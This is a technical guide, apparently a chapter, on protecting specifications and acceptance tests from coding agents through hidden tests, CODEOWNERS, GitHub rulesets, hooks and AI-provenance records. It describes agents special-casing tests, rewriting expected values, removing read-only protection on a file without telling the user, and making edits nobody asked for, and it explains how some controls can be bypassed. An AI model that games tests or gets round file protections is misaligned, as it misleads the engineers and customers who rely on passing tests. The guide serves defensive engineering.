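Suppose the managers have decided to refund the delivery charge once a customer has returned everything, even in separate parcels. The visible test uses the earlier example of a £15 mug, a £25 lamp and £5 delivery:

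```python
def test_delivery_with_separate_returns():
    order = buy({"mug": 15, "lamp": 25}, delivery=5)
    send_back(order, ["mug"])
    send_back(order, ["lamp"])
    assert order.total_refunded == 45
```

The agent's program checks only the current return, so it refunds £40 and the test fails. Instead of correcting the logic, the agent adds a special case:

```python
def refund(order, returned_now):
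    amount = sum(order.prices[item] for item in returned_now)
    if set(returned_now) == set(order.prices):
        amount += order.delivery_paid
    # Special case: matches the order in the visible test
    if order.amount_paid == 45 and returned_now == ["lamp"]:
        amount += 5
    return amount
```

The customer now gets £15 for the mug and £30 for the lamp, and the visible test passes. No reserved file has changed, so a lock on `tests/acceptance/` makes no difference. The hidden test applies the same rule to another order:

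```python
def test_delivery_with_separate_returns_hidden():
    order = buy({"book": 12, "scarf": 18}, delivery=4)
    send_back(order, ["book"])
    send_back(order, ["scarf"])
    assert order.total_refunded == 34
```

The program refunds £30 instead of £34, so the test fails. A correct program would account for everything the customer has returned so far, and would pass both tests without special cases for lamps or scarves.

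The helper functions `buy` and `send_back` belong in `tests/acceptance/` too. If an agent could edit `send_back`, it could add £5 there and make the visible test pass without changing the test. The helpers should also call the same part of the program that the shop's website uses, so that a separate demonstration program can't pass the tests.

When a hidden test fails, the engineer could tell the agent, "The `delivery` rule fails when a customer returns items separately," without giving the items or the amounts. The server's log should show only the name of the rule, because the agent may be able to read the whole test if the log prints it. Once an agent has seen a hidden test's details, the engineer should move that test to the visible folder and write a new hidden one.

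She should also avoid running the hidden tests after every small edit, because an agent that gets a result each time can adjust its code until they pass, even if it never sees the inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents submit several times with feedback raised their honest pass rate on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The hidden tests stay more informative if she runs them once, when the agent reports that it has finished.

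### When the test is wrong

A team that forbids agents from editing tests needs a way to deal with bad ones. Suppose the engineer mistypes the expected refund as £54. An agent that can neither change the test nor report the problem can finish the task only by cheating, and if it does, customers may receive the wrong amount.

The team could put this in `AGENTS.md`: "Do not special-case tests to make them pass. If an acceptance test disagrees with `spec/refunds.md`, stop and report it." The first sentence is the one that worked best for Ghosh. The second resembles an option Zhong and colleagues gave their agents to end a task by flagging it for a human. That option reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so the team shouldn't rely on the instruction alone.

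When the agent reports a problem, an engineer compares the test with the specification. If the specification is right, she corrects the test. If the specification is unclear, she settles the question with the managers and updates the specification before the test. Either way, she makes the change in her own pull request. If she put it in the agent's, the test and the code it checks would change together, and a reviewer might have trouble telling which had been adjusted to fit the other.

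Faulty tests can be common even in widely used collections. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct work. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in a harder collection, SWE-bench Pro, were broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes. These collections reuse tests from existing projects, so tests that a team writes directly from its own specification may well have fewer of these faults.

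Overly strict tests do more damage when they are hidden, because the agent can't see what they require. For example, a hidden test might accept only the message "Refund issued", although the specification doesn't prescribe any wording. An agent that writes "We have refunded you" would fail the test despite meeting the specification. Every hidden test should follow from a rule the agent can read, and naming the rule beside each test makes this easy to check.

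Loosening a strict test can let wrong programs through, so *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* recommends checking that a repaired test accepts correct programs and rejects wrong ones. The refund team could keep two small versions of the program, one correct and one that looks only at the current return. After repairing the delivery test, the engineer would run it on both to confirm that the correct version passes and the other fails.

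### Is it worth writing them by hand?

Writing every test by hand would be a lot of work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the histories of 53 open-source repositories, with the development of each feature divided into stages. The median stage added or changed 426 lines of program code and 416 lines of tests. A team that let agents write the code but wrote all the tests itself might still have to write about half the lines.

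The acceptance tests for the refund service are much smaller. The specification has four rules, and each gets one visible and one hidden test. At about five lines each, the eight tests come to about 40 lines, plus the helpers. Most of the effort goes into deciding what the customer should get, which the engineers have to do for the specification anyway.

There is good evidence that agents write strong tests for individual functions. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to replace them. The researchers then introduced small bugs into the programs, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and counted how many each set of tests detected. On average, each agent's tests detected more bugs than the human-written tests did.

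The advantage shrank on larger projects, where Codex only matched the human tests. It also came partly from the number of tests, since Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many as the projects' developers. That many tests are fine in `tests/unit/`, which nobody has to read line by line, but they would make `tests/acceptance/` hard for a person to check.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) also reports good results. On 41 recent programming-contest problems, an agent's tests outperformed several automatic test-generation methods and the contest's published sample tests. The full set of official tests wasn't public, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent matched the human-written tests used to judge entries.

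Neither study settles who should write acceptance tests. In Pasternak and colleagues' experiment, the programs already passed their developers' tests, so an agent could usually learn the right answer by running the code. That approach fails if the code is wrong. The researchers examined 675 Codex runs more closely and found that 75 (11.1%) had kept flawed expectations. Some of these tests preserved behaviour that the agent had recognised as a mistake, and in others the checks had become too weak to be useful. An agent that based its tests on the faulty refund program's output could write a test expecting £40, and the test would pass.

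Agents are also poor at noticing their own earlier mistakes. In *FeatureArc*, ten agents extended features in stages, without human checks or hidden test results. They passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the completed features worked as a whole. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. An acceptance test written by someone else could have exposed many of these errors before the agent built on them.

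The engineers can still use agents to improve the tests they write. As with the specification, an agent can suggest missing cases for an engineer to decide on. Another agent can introduce small bugs into a copy of `src/` and report which ones the visible acceptance tests miss. If the tests still pass after the agent removes the delivery refund, an engineer needs to write another test.

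## Blocking changes with write permissions and code-ownership rules

The testing procedure for the refund service works only if agents don't edit `tests/acceptance/`. A team can try to ensure this with anything from a sentence in `AGENTS.md` to a rule on the hosting service. All of these controls prevent some unwanted edits, but one that the agent can change or switch off works only while the agent complies, so it doesn't count as enforcement.

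| Control | What it stops | What can get past it | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Edits by an agent that notices the instruction and follows it | An agent that overlooks it or puts the task first | Usually, since it is a file in the repository |
| Permission rule in the agent's tool | Edits that the tool recognises as forbidden | Changes the rule doesn't cover, and other tools | Often |
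| Hook | Edits or commits that the hook checks | Work on a machine without the hook | Often, if it runs under the agent's account |
| Read-only file or sandbox | Writes by the agent's account to that copy | Edits to another copy | Only if its account may lift the lock |
| Rule on the server | Pushes or merges that break the rule | Exempt accounts and careless approvals | Not without administrator rights |

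### Written instructions

The easiest control to add is a line in `AGENTS.md` such as "Do not edit `tests/acceptance/`." Many projects already have a file for such instructions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` at the root of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

Agents follow these instruction files unevenly. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 public repositories, along with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. They used a language model to turn the rules into scripts that checked the commits, and found 2,053 rules that applied to at least one commit. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of the rules every time and 37.3% never. Compliance was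 lower for rules about testing (49.2%) than for rules about implementation details (63.6%).

These figures are rough. Half of the rules applied to three commits or fewer, which makes "always" and "never" results more likely, although the split persisted when the researchers excluded the rules with the least evidence. In a manual check, only 67 of 94 scripts tested their rule correctly. Some of the faulty scripts were stricter than the rule, while others counted a commit as compliant if they found no evidence either way. The study also doesn't report separately on rules that forbid editing a file. Still, it gives a team good reason not to assume that agents will follow one rule because they follow the others.

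*ContextCov* (2026) suggests that an agent may break a rule because it doesn't attend to it while working, or because it gives priority to finishing the task or to patterns in the existing code. Rearranging the instruction file doesn't seem to help much with either problem. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested file size, the rule's position, splitting instructions across files, and contradictions between files in 1,650 controlled sessions, and found no detectable effect on compliance from any of them. Compliance did tend to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session.

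Ghosh's experiments with special-casing showed that a well-chosen sentence can still change behaviour a great deal. This is also a reason to protect the instruction file itself, since anyone who can edit it, including an agent, can cause changes far beyond that file. In the 20 runs where Xu and Wu saw Codex rewrite working code to match an outdated `AGENTS.md`, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files.

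Agents can also interpret the same instruction differently. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* gave four agents a 278-word rules file with an instruction to make certain operations safe to repeat. Codex applied this to parts of the program that the tasks hadn't mentioned. It passed 67.7% of the hidden tests with the rules file and 99.0% without it. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

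In the same experiment, three of the agents worked on tasks that could lead them to make forbidden requests to a mock web service, which was behind a gate. Agents attempted a forbidden request in three of 45 runs without the rules file and two of 45 with it. The gate blocked every attempt, and its effect didn't depend on how an agent interpreted a written rule. There were too few attempts to show whether the file helped, and a mistake in the script left the gate on in every run.

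### Permission rules and hooks

Most coding agents let users forbid edits to particular paths or require confirmation first. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) goes further by giving each agent a tier of permissions. A "readonly" agent can search and read. A "scribe" can also write, but only in folders the team has declared, and it cannot run commands. The refund team could make an agent that updates the user guide a scribe, since it only needs to write to the guide.

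Narrow permissions also help with agents that aren't malicious. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine tasks, such as deleting a file or moving a function, and checked what else they had changed. On the file-management tasks, the OpenHands agent modified existing files without being asked in 2% of cases with GPT-5, 12.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.5% with Qwen-Coder-30B. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do this less often. The researchers argue that better control over agents' actions matters more than better prompts. Adding purpose-built tools and guidelines reduced misbehaviour by 52% in one agent and 32% in another, but the experiment tested the tools and guidelines together, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction came from the tools.

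A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a set point, such as before the agent uses a tool or before Git saves a commit. The refund team could use a hook at either point to refuse any change in `tests/acceptance/` and print "Report the problem to an engineer instead." *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) stresses that a hook must be able to reject an action before it happens. A hook that only logs the action would still let the change through.

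Agents can circumvent permission rules and hooks in their own environment. One example is donttouch, a small program that combines read-only files, Git hooks and written instructions. Its documentation compares it to "a sign and velvet rope" and warns that agents can get around it. These controls are worth having because they catch accidents within seconds, long before a reviewer would see them, but they shouldn't be the only protection for a reserved file.

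### Read-only files and sandboxes

The operating system grants write access to files by account. An agent running under an engineer's account has the engineer's permissions, which normally include making a read-only file writable again. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that noticed a file was read-only, removed the protection and edited the file without telling the user, even though its instructions included a policy on protected files. In another case, the agent's account lacked permission to remove the protection, and the file stayed unchanged.

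The refund team should therefore run each agent under its own account, in a container (an isolated environment with its own files) where `spec/` and `tests/acceptance/` are read-only. Only an administrator should be able to make them writable. Engineers can keep writable copies of the repository elsewhere.

Locking the test files does not protect the other files that affect their results. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), a paper on hiding source files from an agent, concludes that a team has to control the build files too, because they determine what the machine does with the protected files. It also notes that an instruction file "enforces nothing". In the refund service, the equivalents of the build files are the scripts that select and run the acceptance tests.

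A local lock also protects only one copy of the repository. An agent on a colleague's laptop or a cloud service may have no such lock, but its changes must still pass through the hosting service to reach customers. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* tells teams to enforce rules in continuous integration (CI), because "Prompts are suggestions. CI is a gate." One example is a job that fails if the number of tests falls below a number stored in a file. A team that copies this job should reserve that file too.

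### How code ownership works

On GitHub, a team assigns responsibility for files in a text file named `CODEOWNERS`. Each line contains a path pattern followed by one or more people or teams. Suppose two of the four engineers agree to look after the reserved files and form a team called `keepers`. The refund service's file could be:

```
# Default for the whole repository
*                      @shop/engineers

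# Reserved files
/spec/                 @shop/keepers
/tests/acceptance/     @shop/keepers
/design/decisions.md   @shop/keepers
/AGENTS.md             @shop/keepers
/CLAUDE.md             @shop/keepers
/AI_POLICY.md          @shop/keepers
/.github/              @shop/keepers
```

The line for `CLAUDE.md` is useful even if the file doesn't exist yet, because some agents look for a file with that name, and an agent could otherwise create one without a keeper's approval.

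GitHub's *About code owners* explains how the patterns work. In `/spec/`, the leading slash ties the pattern to the top of the repository, and the trailing slash makes it cover the whole folder, including subfolders. Without the leading slash, `spec/` would match a folder of that name anywhere in the repository. The pattern `docs/*` covers files directly inside `docs/` but not those in its subfolders. Patterns are case-sensitive, so `/Spec/` would not match the `spec` folder.

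If several lines match a file, only the last one counts. A change to `tests/acceptance/test_delivery.py` matches both `*` and the later `/tests/acceptance/`, so it belongs to the keepers. This order lets a team state a default first and then list exceptions, but a new line can easily undo an exception by accident. If somebody adds `*.py @shop/engineers` at the bottom, the engineers take over every acceptance test written in Python, even though the keepers' line is still there. If the last matching line names no owner, the file has none. To give a path two owners, the team must put both on the same line.

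GitHub gives no warning on the pull request when it skips a `CODEOWNERS` line with invalid syntax, or when it assigns no owner because the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access. The page for the `CODEOWNERS` file highlights these problems, so tenthirtyam's *CODEOWNERS* recommends checking owners' access after adding them. GitHub looks for the file in `.github/`, then at the top of the repository, then in `docs/`, and uses only the first one it finds.

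For each pull request, GitHub uses the version of `CODEOWNERS` on the branch that would receive the change, so an agent can't choose its own reviewers by editing the file in the same pull request. If somebody merges such an edit, however, it applies to every later pull request, so the keepers also own `.github/`, where the file is stored. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found that only 16 of 645 `CODEOWNERS` files had a line specifically for the file itself, although broader patterns such as `*` covered it in many others.

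By default, a matching line only sends the owner a request for review, and anyone else with permission can merge the change without waiting. Lulla and colleagues looked at the latest merged pull request that changed an owned file in each of 162 repositories, and found that an owner had reviewed, approved or merged it in only about 40%. The data end in October 2024 and don't show which repositories required approval, but they suggest that many owners never act on these requests.

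To make approval compulsory, an administrator has to switch on "Require review from Code Owners" for the main branch. GitHub then blocks any pull request that changes an owned file until an owner approves it. If a line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

GitLab has a similar system in its paid tiers. According to GitLab's *Code Owners*, an owner's approval is needed only if the team requires it on a protected branch, and files that don't match any line don't need it. The same is true of new files, so a team that creates a second folder of acceptance tests has to add a line for it.

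GitLab also lets teams group lines into sections. Within a section, the last matching line applies, as on GitHub. GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration* shows how to set the number of approvals per section. For example, the heading `[Documentation][2]` requires two. A `^` before the heading makes approval optional in merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests, but GitLab still requires it if somebody pushes directly to the protected branch. If a line has no valid owner, which can happen through a typo, merge requests treat the rule as approved because nobody could satisfy it, according to GitLab's help text on one university's server.

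### Required reviewers

In November 2025, GitHub added a rule that requires approval from specific teams when a pull request changes certain files. An administrator sets it in a ruleset, a named list of rules that GitHub applies to one or more repositories. It differs from code ownership in several ways, set out partly in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*:

| | `CODEOWNERS` | Required-reviewer rule |
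|---|---|---|
| Where the rule is stored | In a file in the repository | In the ruleset |
| Who can be a reviewer | People and teams | Teams only, up to 15 |
| Approvals needed | One, from any listed owner, if an administrator makes it compulsory | 0 to 10 from each team |
| Excluding a file from a broader pattern | A later line with another owner or none | A pattern that starts with `!` |

The new rule is harder for an agent to weaken because it isn't stored in a file that a pull request can change. It can also require approval from two different teams, whereas if both are listed on one `CODEOWNERS` line, approval from either is enough. GitHub describes the rule as an addition to `CODEOWNERS`, not a replacement, since the file is still used to record who is responsible for which code and to request optional reviews.

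For a team of four engineers, compulsory code ownership is probably enough. If both keepers had to approve every change to the specification, neither could make one, because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. A larger team could reasonably require two approvals for `tests/acceptance/` and one for everything else.

### Push rules

A push rule takes effect when somebody tries to upload commits to the repository, before code ownership and required reviewers apply at the merge. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, a push rule can reject any commit that changes a listed path, on every branch and in every fork (a separate copy of the repository on GitHub). Only people, teams or apps on the rule's bypass list can push such a commit.

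This is GitHub's closest equivalent to a rule that only people may write a file. The refund team can put the engineers on the bypass list and leave the agents off it. This works only if the agents have their own accounts, because GitHub treats a push made with an engineer's credentials as the engineer's own.

Push rules work only in private and internal repositories and require at least the GitHub Team plan, so a public open-source project has to rely on the merge gate. Push rules are also too strict for files that agents may sometimes edit. The engineers let agents suggest text for `design/decisions.md` and add obvious things, such as a missing test command, to `AGENTS.md`, so those two files should have required code owners but no push rule.

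### Settings for the refund service

The push rule below protects the files that only people may write. It adapts an example from *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) that locks a project's workflow files. The number after `actor_id` identifies the engineers' team.

```json
{
  "name": "human-written-files",
  "target": "push",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "rules": [{
    "type": "file_path_restriction",
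    "parameters": {
      "restricted_file_paths": [
        "spec/**/*",
        "tests/acceptance/**/*",
        ".github/**/*",
        "AI_POLICY.md"
      ]
    }
  }],
  "bypass_actors": [{
    "actor_id": 1234,
    "actor_type": "Team",
    "bypass_mode": "always"
  }]
}
```

A second ruleset protects the main branch, with nobody on its bypass list. It should:

- require a pull request with at least one approval
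- require review from code owners
- cancel existing approvals when new commits change the diff, so that nobody can add an edited test after a keeper has approved
- require the acceptance tests to pass, and accept the result only from the app that runs them, because GitHub otherwise lets anyone with write access report a result

GitHub recommends requiring pull requests first, then adding `CODEOWNERS`, and then requiring owners' approval. A small team can do this in an afternoon, but it should then try a harmless trial edit from an agent's account to confirm that GitHub rejects it.

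The rules for `.github/` need as much care as the rules for the tests, because this folder contains the workflow files, which define what the server runs on each change. An agent that can edit them could stop the acceptance tests from running without changing the tests themselves. GitHub also advises protecting agents' instruction files, skills and the settings that connect agents to outside services, because one change there can affect many later sessions. The refund team should add these files to `CODEOWNERS` if it starts using them.

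A merge gate doesn't fully protect instruction files, because an agent that edits `AGENTS.md` on its own branch may load the new version in its next session there before any keeper sees it. GitLab's playbook encourages teams to let agents improve their own instructions. That may work for build commands, but the playbook's sample `AGENTS.md` also lists the files that agents must not touch. The refund team can reduce the risk by starting each task from the main branch's copy of `AGENTS.md`.

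The rulesets are not files in the repository, and only someone with administrator access, or a custom role that allows it, can edit them. The agents' accounts should have only write access, because an agent that could edit the rulesets could disable them. Anyone with read access can view the active rules, so any engineer can check them.

### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to refund the delivery charge when a customer returns everything in separate parcels. The agent edits `src/refunds.py`, but the program still refunds £40 instead of £45. The agent then changes the expected refund in `tests/acceptance/test_delivery.py` from 45 to 40.

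`AGENTS.md` forbids this, but the session is long and the agent has lost track of the rule. Nobody has set up the permission rules, the hooks or the container on the laptop where it is running, so nothing stops it from committing both files.

When the agent pushes the commit, GitHub rejects the whole push, including the harmless edit to `src/refunds.py`, because the commit changes a restricted path and the agent's account isn't on the bypass list. The agent has to remove the test edit from the commit, since a second commit that restores the original number would still leave the forbidden edit in the first.

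The agent pushes a new commit that contains only `src/refunds.py` and opens a pull request. The server runs the original acceptance test, which expects £45, and the test fails. The agent corrects the program so that it counts everything the customer has returned so far, and the tests pass. An engineer reads the diff and approves it. No keeper has to approve because the pull request doesn't change any reserved files.

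In a public repository without a push rule, the first commit would have reached a pull request with both files. The server should still restore the original tests before running them, so the faulty program would fail. If the workflow ran the edited test, the program would pass, and the pull request would need only a keeper's approval.

That approval covers the whole pull request, including files the keeper didn't read. A keeper who looks closely at the new code in `src/` and clicks "Approve" has also accepted the change from 45 to 40. The team can prevent this by rejecting any pull request that changes both `src/` and `tests/acceptance/` and asking the author to split it.

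### Changes that touch everyone's files

Path rules work best when whoever makes a change knows who owns the files. tianpan.co's *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet* argues that this can't be assumed of coding agents. An engineer who edits the billing code usually knows that another team owns it and warns that team first. An agent told to replace an outdated logging function may change 400 directories in an afternoon, and GitHub then requests reviews from 40 teams that weren't expecting them. If every approval is required, one absent owner can hold up the whole change while the surrounding code keeps changing.

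The article is an argument from experience and doesn't measure how often this happens. But the problem follows from how `CODEOWNERS` works, and anyone who has renamed something across a large project will recognize it. The article proposes several remedies, and GitHub's existing features support some of them.

**The person who started the agent reviews the change first.** GitHub doesn't automatically request reviews from code owners while a pull request is a draft. An agent can therefore open every pull request as a draft, and the engineer who assigned the task can mark it as ready after checking it, so that code owners are asked to review only changes someone has taken responsibility for. This fits what reviewers want, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and Roy, 2026). Its survey of 239 practitioners found that the effort of reviewing AI-written pull requests depended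 on factors such as a limited scope, a stated reason for the change and an identifiable person who would maintain it after merging.

**Approval can be required for only some paths.** Making code owners' approval compulsory affects every owned file. A large organisation can instead use `CODEOWNERS` only to request reviews, and apply the required-reviewer rule to the few paths that need guaranteed approval. It can also set a team's required approvals to zero, so that the team is added to the pull request and sees the change but nobody has to wait for it. The article suggests giving such teams a deadline to object to mechanical changes.

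Replacing the same function in 10,000 files is one decision applied 10,000 times, so the team that owns the function can approve the replacement rule, and somebody can then check a random sample of the results.

Sampling can catch errors that an agent repeats in many places, but it is a poor way to find a single bad edit. If a change touches 400 files and damages one, a random sample of 20 files has only a 5% chance of including the damaged file. That may be acceptable if the damage is to a logging function, but not if it is to an acceptance test that now expects £40.

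Sweeping changes should therefore exclude reserved files. When an engineer asks the agent to rename "order total" to "amount paid" throughout the refund service, the agent can make the change in `src/` and `tests/unit/`, but the push rule blocks it from changing the specification and the acceptance tests. An engineer then edits those by hand in a separate pull request. If the acceptance tests call the program by the old name, the agent can keep both names working until the engineer has finished.

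The article opposes splitting a sweeping change into one pull request per team, because this requires more coordination and can leave the migration half finished. Separating the reserved files adds only one pull request and, for a short list of files, takes a few minutes.

### What approval cannot show

These controls can keep an agent's account from changing a reserved file, but they can't establish that a person wrote its contents. If an engineer on the bypass list pastes a chatbot's paragraph into `spec/refunds.md`, GitHub accepts her push, and a keeper who agrees with the paragraph can approve it. The approval is evidence only that the keeper accepts the paragraph, and requiring more owners to approve it wouldn't show who wrote it.

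## Recording which changes came from AI

A keeper who approves a paragraph in `spec/refunds.md` may not know whether a colleague or a model wrote it. A provenance record, which stores data about the person, tool or model that produced a change, can help. It works best if a tool creates it at the time of the change. Three kinds are in use: trailers in commit messages, line-by-line notes that a program records while an agent works, and records in a shared format called Agent Trace.

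### Trailers in commit messages

Suppose an agent changes the program so that it refunds the delivery charge after separate returns. Its commit message, with a trailer as the last line, might be:

```
Refund delivery after separate returns

Count everything the customer has returned so far.

Co-Authored-By: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The coding tool adds the last line when it makes the commit, so nobody has to remember it. GitHub then displays Claude as a co-author beside the engineer. Anyone with a copy of the repository can list the commits to the specification that carry this trailer:

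```
git log -i --grep='^Co-Authored-By: Claude' -- spec/
```

The `-i` makes the search ignore case, because agents don't all capitalise the trailer the same way. Hora and Robbes searched author names and co-author trailers for the names of coding agents. They checked 500 of the matching commits by hand, and all were correct. A trailer that names an agent is therefore good evidence that an agent took part, though it doesn't show how much of the commit the agent wrote.

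Trailers are also easy to count. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected almost 7.8 million commits with Claude's trailer, from 185,517 authors over 13 months. It describes Claude Code as adding the trailer to every commit, but *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can replace Claude Code's credit line with any text. It also reports that Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

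A trailer covers a whole commit. If an engineer writes a rule in `spec/refunds.md`, an agent writes the code for it, and both go into one commit, the trailer doesn't show who wrote which. Squash merging makes this worse by combining all the commits on a branch into one. The new commit may lose the trailers, or keep them and make it look as if the agent wrote everything.

An engineer can delete a trailer before she pushes the commit, and whoever squash-merges a pull request can edit the final message. Once the commit is on the main branch, removing the trailer is harder to hide. Git computes a commit's identifier partly from its message, so editing the message changes the identifier, and the commit no longer matches everyone else's copy.

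### Notes on individual lines

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that records which lines an agent wrote. OpenAI hired its founders in 2026, as Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported that September, and the project is now part of OpenAI. Git AI builds its record in these steps:

1. Just before an agent edits a file, Git AI saves a checkpoint, a snapshot that stays on the engineer's machine. It attributes anything that has changed since the previous checkpoint to a person.
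2. Just after the edit, it saves another checkpoint and attributes the new changes to the agent.
3. When somebody commits the work, it combines the checkpoints into a list of files and line numbers, and attaches the list to the commit as a Git note. Git stores notes separately, so the commit's message and identifier stay the same.

For a commit that changed both the specification and the program, the note might begin like this:

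```
spec/refunds.md
  session_1 14-15
src/refunds.py
  session_1 8,10-21
```

Below the list, the note describes each session, including the agent, model, engineer and a link to the full conversation. In this case, the agent wrote lines 14 and 15 of the specification, which contain the `delivery` rule.

To find out who wrote a line in the current file, Git AI first runs `git blame`, which finds the commit that last changed the line and the line's number in that commit. Git AI then looks up that number in the commit's note.

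Rebasing complicates this. Suppose an engineer adds a two-line rule above `delivery` on the main branch while the agent's branch is still open. Rebasing the agent's branch recreates its commits on top of the updated main branch, with new identifiers. The note is still attached to the old commit, and the `delivery` rule has moved to lines 16 and 17.

Git AI therefore rebuilds the notes. It takes the attributions from the end of the original branch, goes through the new commits in order, and matches the lines each one adds against the original text. The new commit gets a note with `session_1 16-17`. This is meant to work even if somebody reordered or slightly changed the lines while resolving a conflict. For a squash, Git AI merges the notes of all the original commits into one, so the agent's lines can still be told apart from the engineer's. Rebuilding the notes usually takes no more than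 a tenth of a second, according to Git AI.

This is more precise than a trailer, but it depends on a lot of software working correctly. Git AI's *Changelog* describes several faults that the developers have since fixed:

- Copilot, Codex and Cursor each changed the names of their editing tools or added a new one, which "silently left AI edits untracked".
- Some squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks dropped notes or attributed lines to the wrong author.
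- In repositories with about a thousand commits an hour, so many people were pushing notes at once that some notes never arrived.

In each case, a missing note could make an agent's work look like a person's. A team that relies on these notes should test its own way of merging and repeat the test after updating an agent.

Pasted text is a bigger problem for a reserved file. Git AI attributes changes to an agent only if the agent reports them. If an engineer copies a paragraph from a chatbot in her browser into `spec/refunds.md`, no agent reports the change, so the next checkpoint attributes the paragraph to her.

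The notes are also easy to avoid or remove. An engineer who works on a machine without Git AI produces none. Anyone with write access to the notes can replace or delete one without changing the commit's identifier.

### A shared format

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for recording AI contributions in a form that any tool can read. A record for the `delivery` rule might be:

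```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "7c1e4b52-93a6-4f0d-8b27-5d6f1a90c3e4",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "3f7a2b1c9d8e4f60a5b7c2d1e8f9034a6b5c7d8e"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "spec/refunds.md",
    "conversations": [{
      "contributor": { "type": "ai" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 14, "end_line": 15 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The tool that makes the edit writes the record. The `revision` identifies the commit, and the line numbers apply to the file as it was in that commit. As with Git AI, someone who wants to know where a line came from runs `git blame` to find the commit and then looks for a matching range. A record can also include a hash, a short code computed from the text, which helps a tool find the lines if they move.

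The `type` has four possible values:

| Label | Meaning | What the refund team could do in a human-written file |
|---|---|---|
| `human` | A person wrote it directly | Accept it, subject to normal review |
| `ai` | AI generated it | Reject it |
| `mixed` | A person edited AI text, or AI edited a person's text | Ask the author what happened |
| `unknown` | Nobody can determine the origin | Ask the author what happened |

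The `mixed` label is the least helpful one for a reservation because it covers both a model's paragraph in which an engineer changed three words and an engineer's paragraph in which an agent corrected a spelling mistake.

Cursor lets whoever implements the format decide where to store the records and what to do with them after a rebase. A tool that ignores rebases will leave records that refer to commits no longer on the branch. Who can delete a record depends on where it is stored. If it is a file in the repository, an agent with write access can edit or delete it.

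Even a valid record may be of little use, because the draft doesn't require a commit identifier or a contributor label. The draft's formal rules accept only two-part version numbers, such as 1.0, but its examples use 0.1.0, so a strict checker would reject them.

### Checking the record before a merge

The push rule for the refund service blocks edits to reserved files from the agents' accounts, but not from an agent that uses an engineer's account. A provenance check can catch some of these edits. The script below looks at every commit in a pull request that changes a human-written file, and fails if the author's details or a trailer name an agent:

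```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
reserved="spec tests/acceptance .github AI_POLICY.md"
agents="claude|copilot|cursor|codex|devin|jules"
status=0

for commit in $(git rev-list --full-history origin/main..HEAD -- $reserved); do
  record=$(git show -s \
    --format='%an %ae %(trailers:key=Co-authored-by,key=Assisted-by)' "$commit")
  if echo "$record" | grep -qiE "$agents"; then
    echo "$commit changes a reserved file and names an agent."
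    status=1
  fi
done

exit $status
```

The script also looks for Assisted-by, the trailer that the Linux kernel used to require. It belongs in `.github/`, where the agents' accounts can't change it, and an administrator has to require the check on the main branch. The server needs the branch's full history, since it can't check commits it hasn't downloaded.

Suppose an engineer runs an agent on her laptop under her own account and asks it to add support for gift vouchers. The agent writes the code and also adds a rule to `spec/refunds.md`. GitHub accepts the push because the credentials are hers. But the agent's tool has added its usual trailer, so the check fails and GitHub won't merge the pull request. The engineer removes the agent's rule from the branch's commits, decides with the managers how vouchers should work, and writes the rule herself.

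She could also have passed the check by deleting the trailer. The check is good at catching accidents, but it won't stop anyone who wants to get around it.

The check will also reject a paragraph that an engineer wrote if an agent commits it and adds its own co-author line. The simplest solution is for engineers to commit changes to reserved files themselves, separately from any code. The list of agent names can also match a person, because Claude, Devin and Jules are people's names too. A team with a colleague called Jules should match agents' exact email addresses instead.

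With Git AI's notes, the check could look only at lines in the reserved files, so it would accept a commit in which an engineer wrote the specification and an agent wrote the code. With Agent Trace, it could reject changes labelled `ai` and refer those labelled `mixed` or `unknown` to a keeper.

### How much the records miss

The clearest evidence comes from a project where the right answer is known. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe how agents translated a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a proof language. People set the goals, settled disagreements with the original paper and checked the final statements, but agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean and made every commit.

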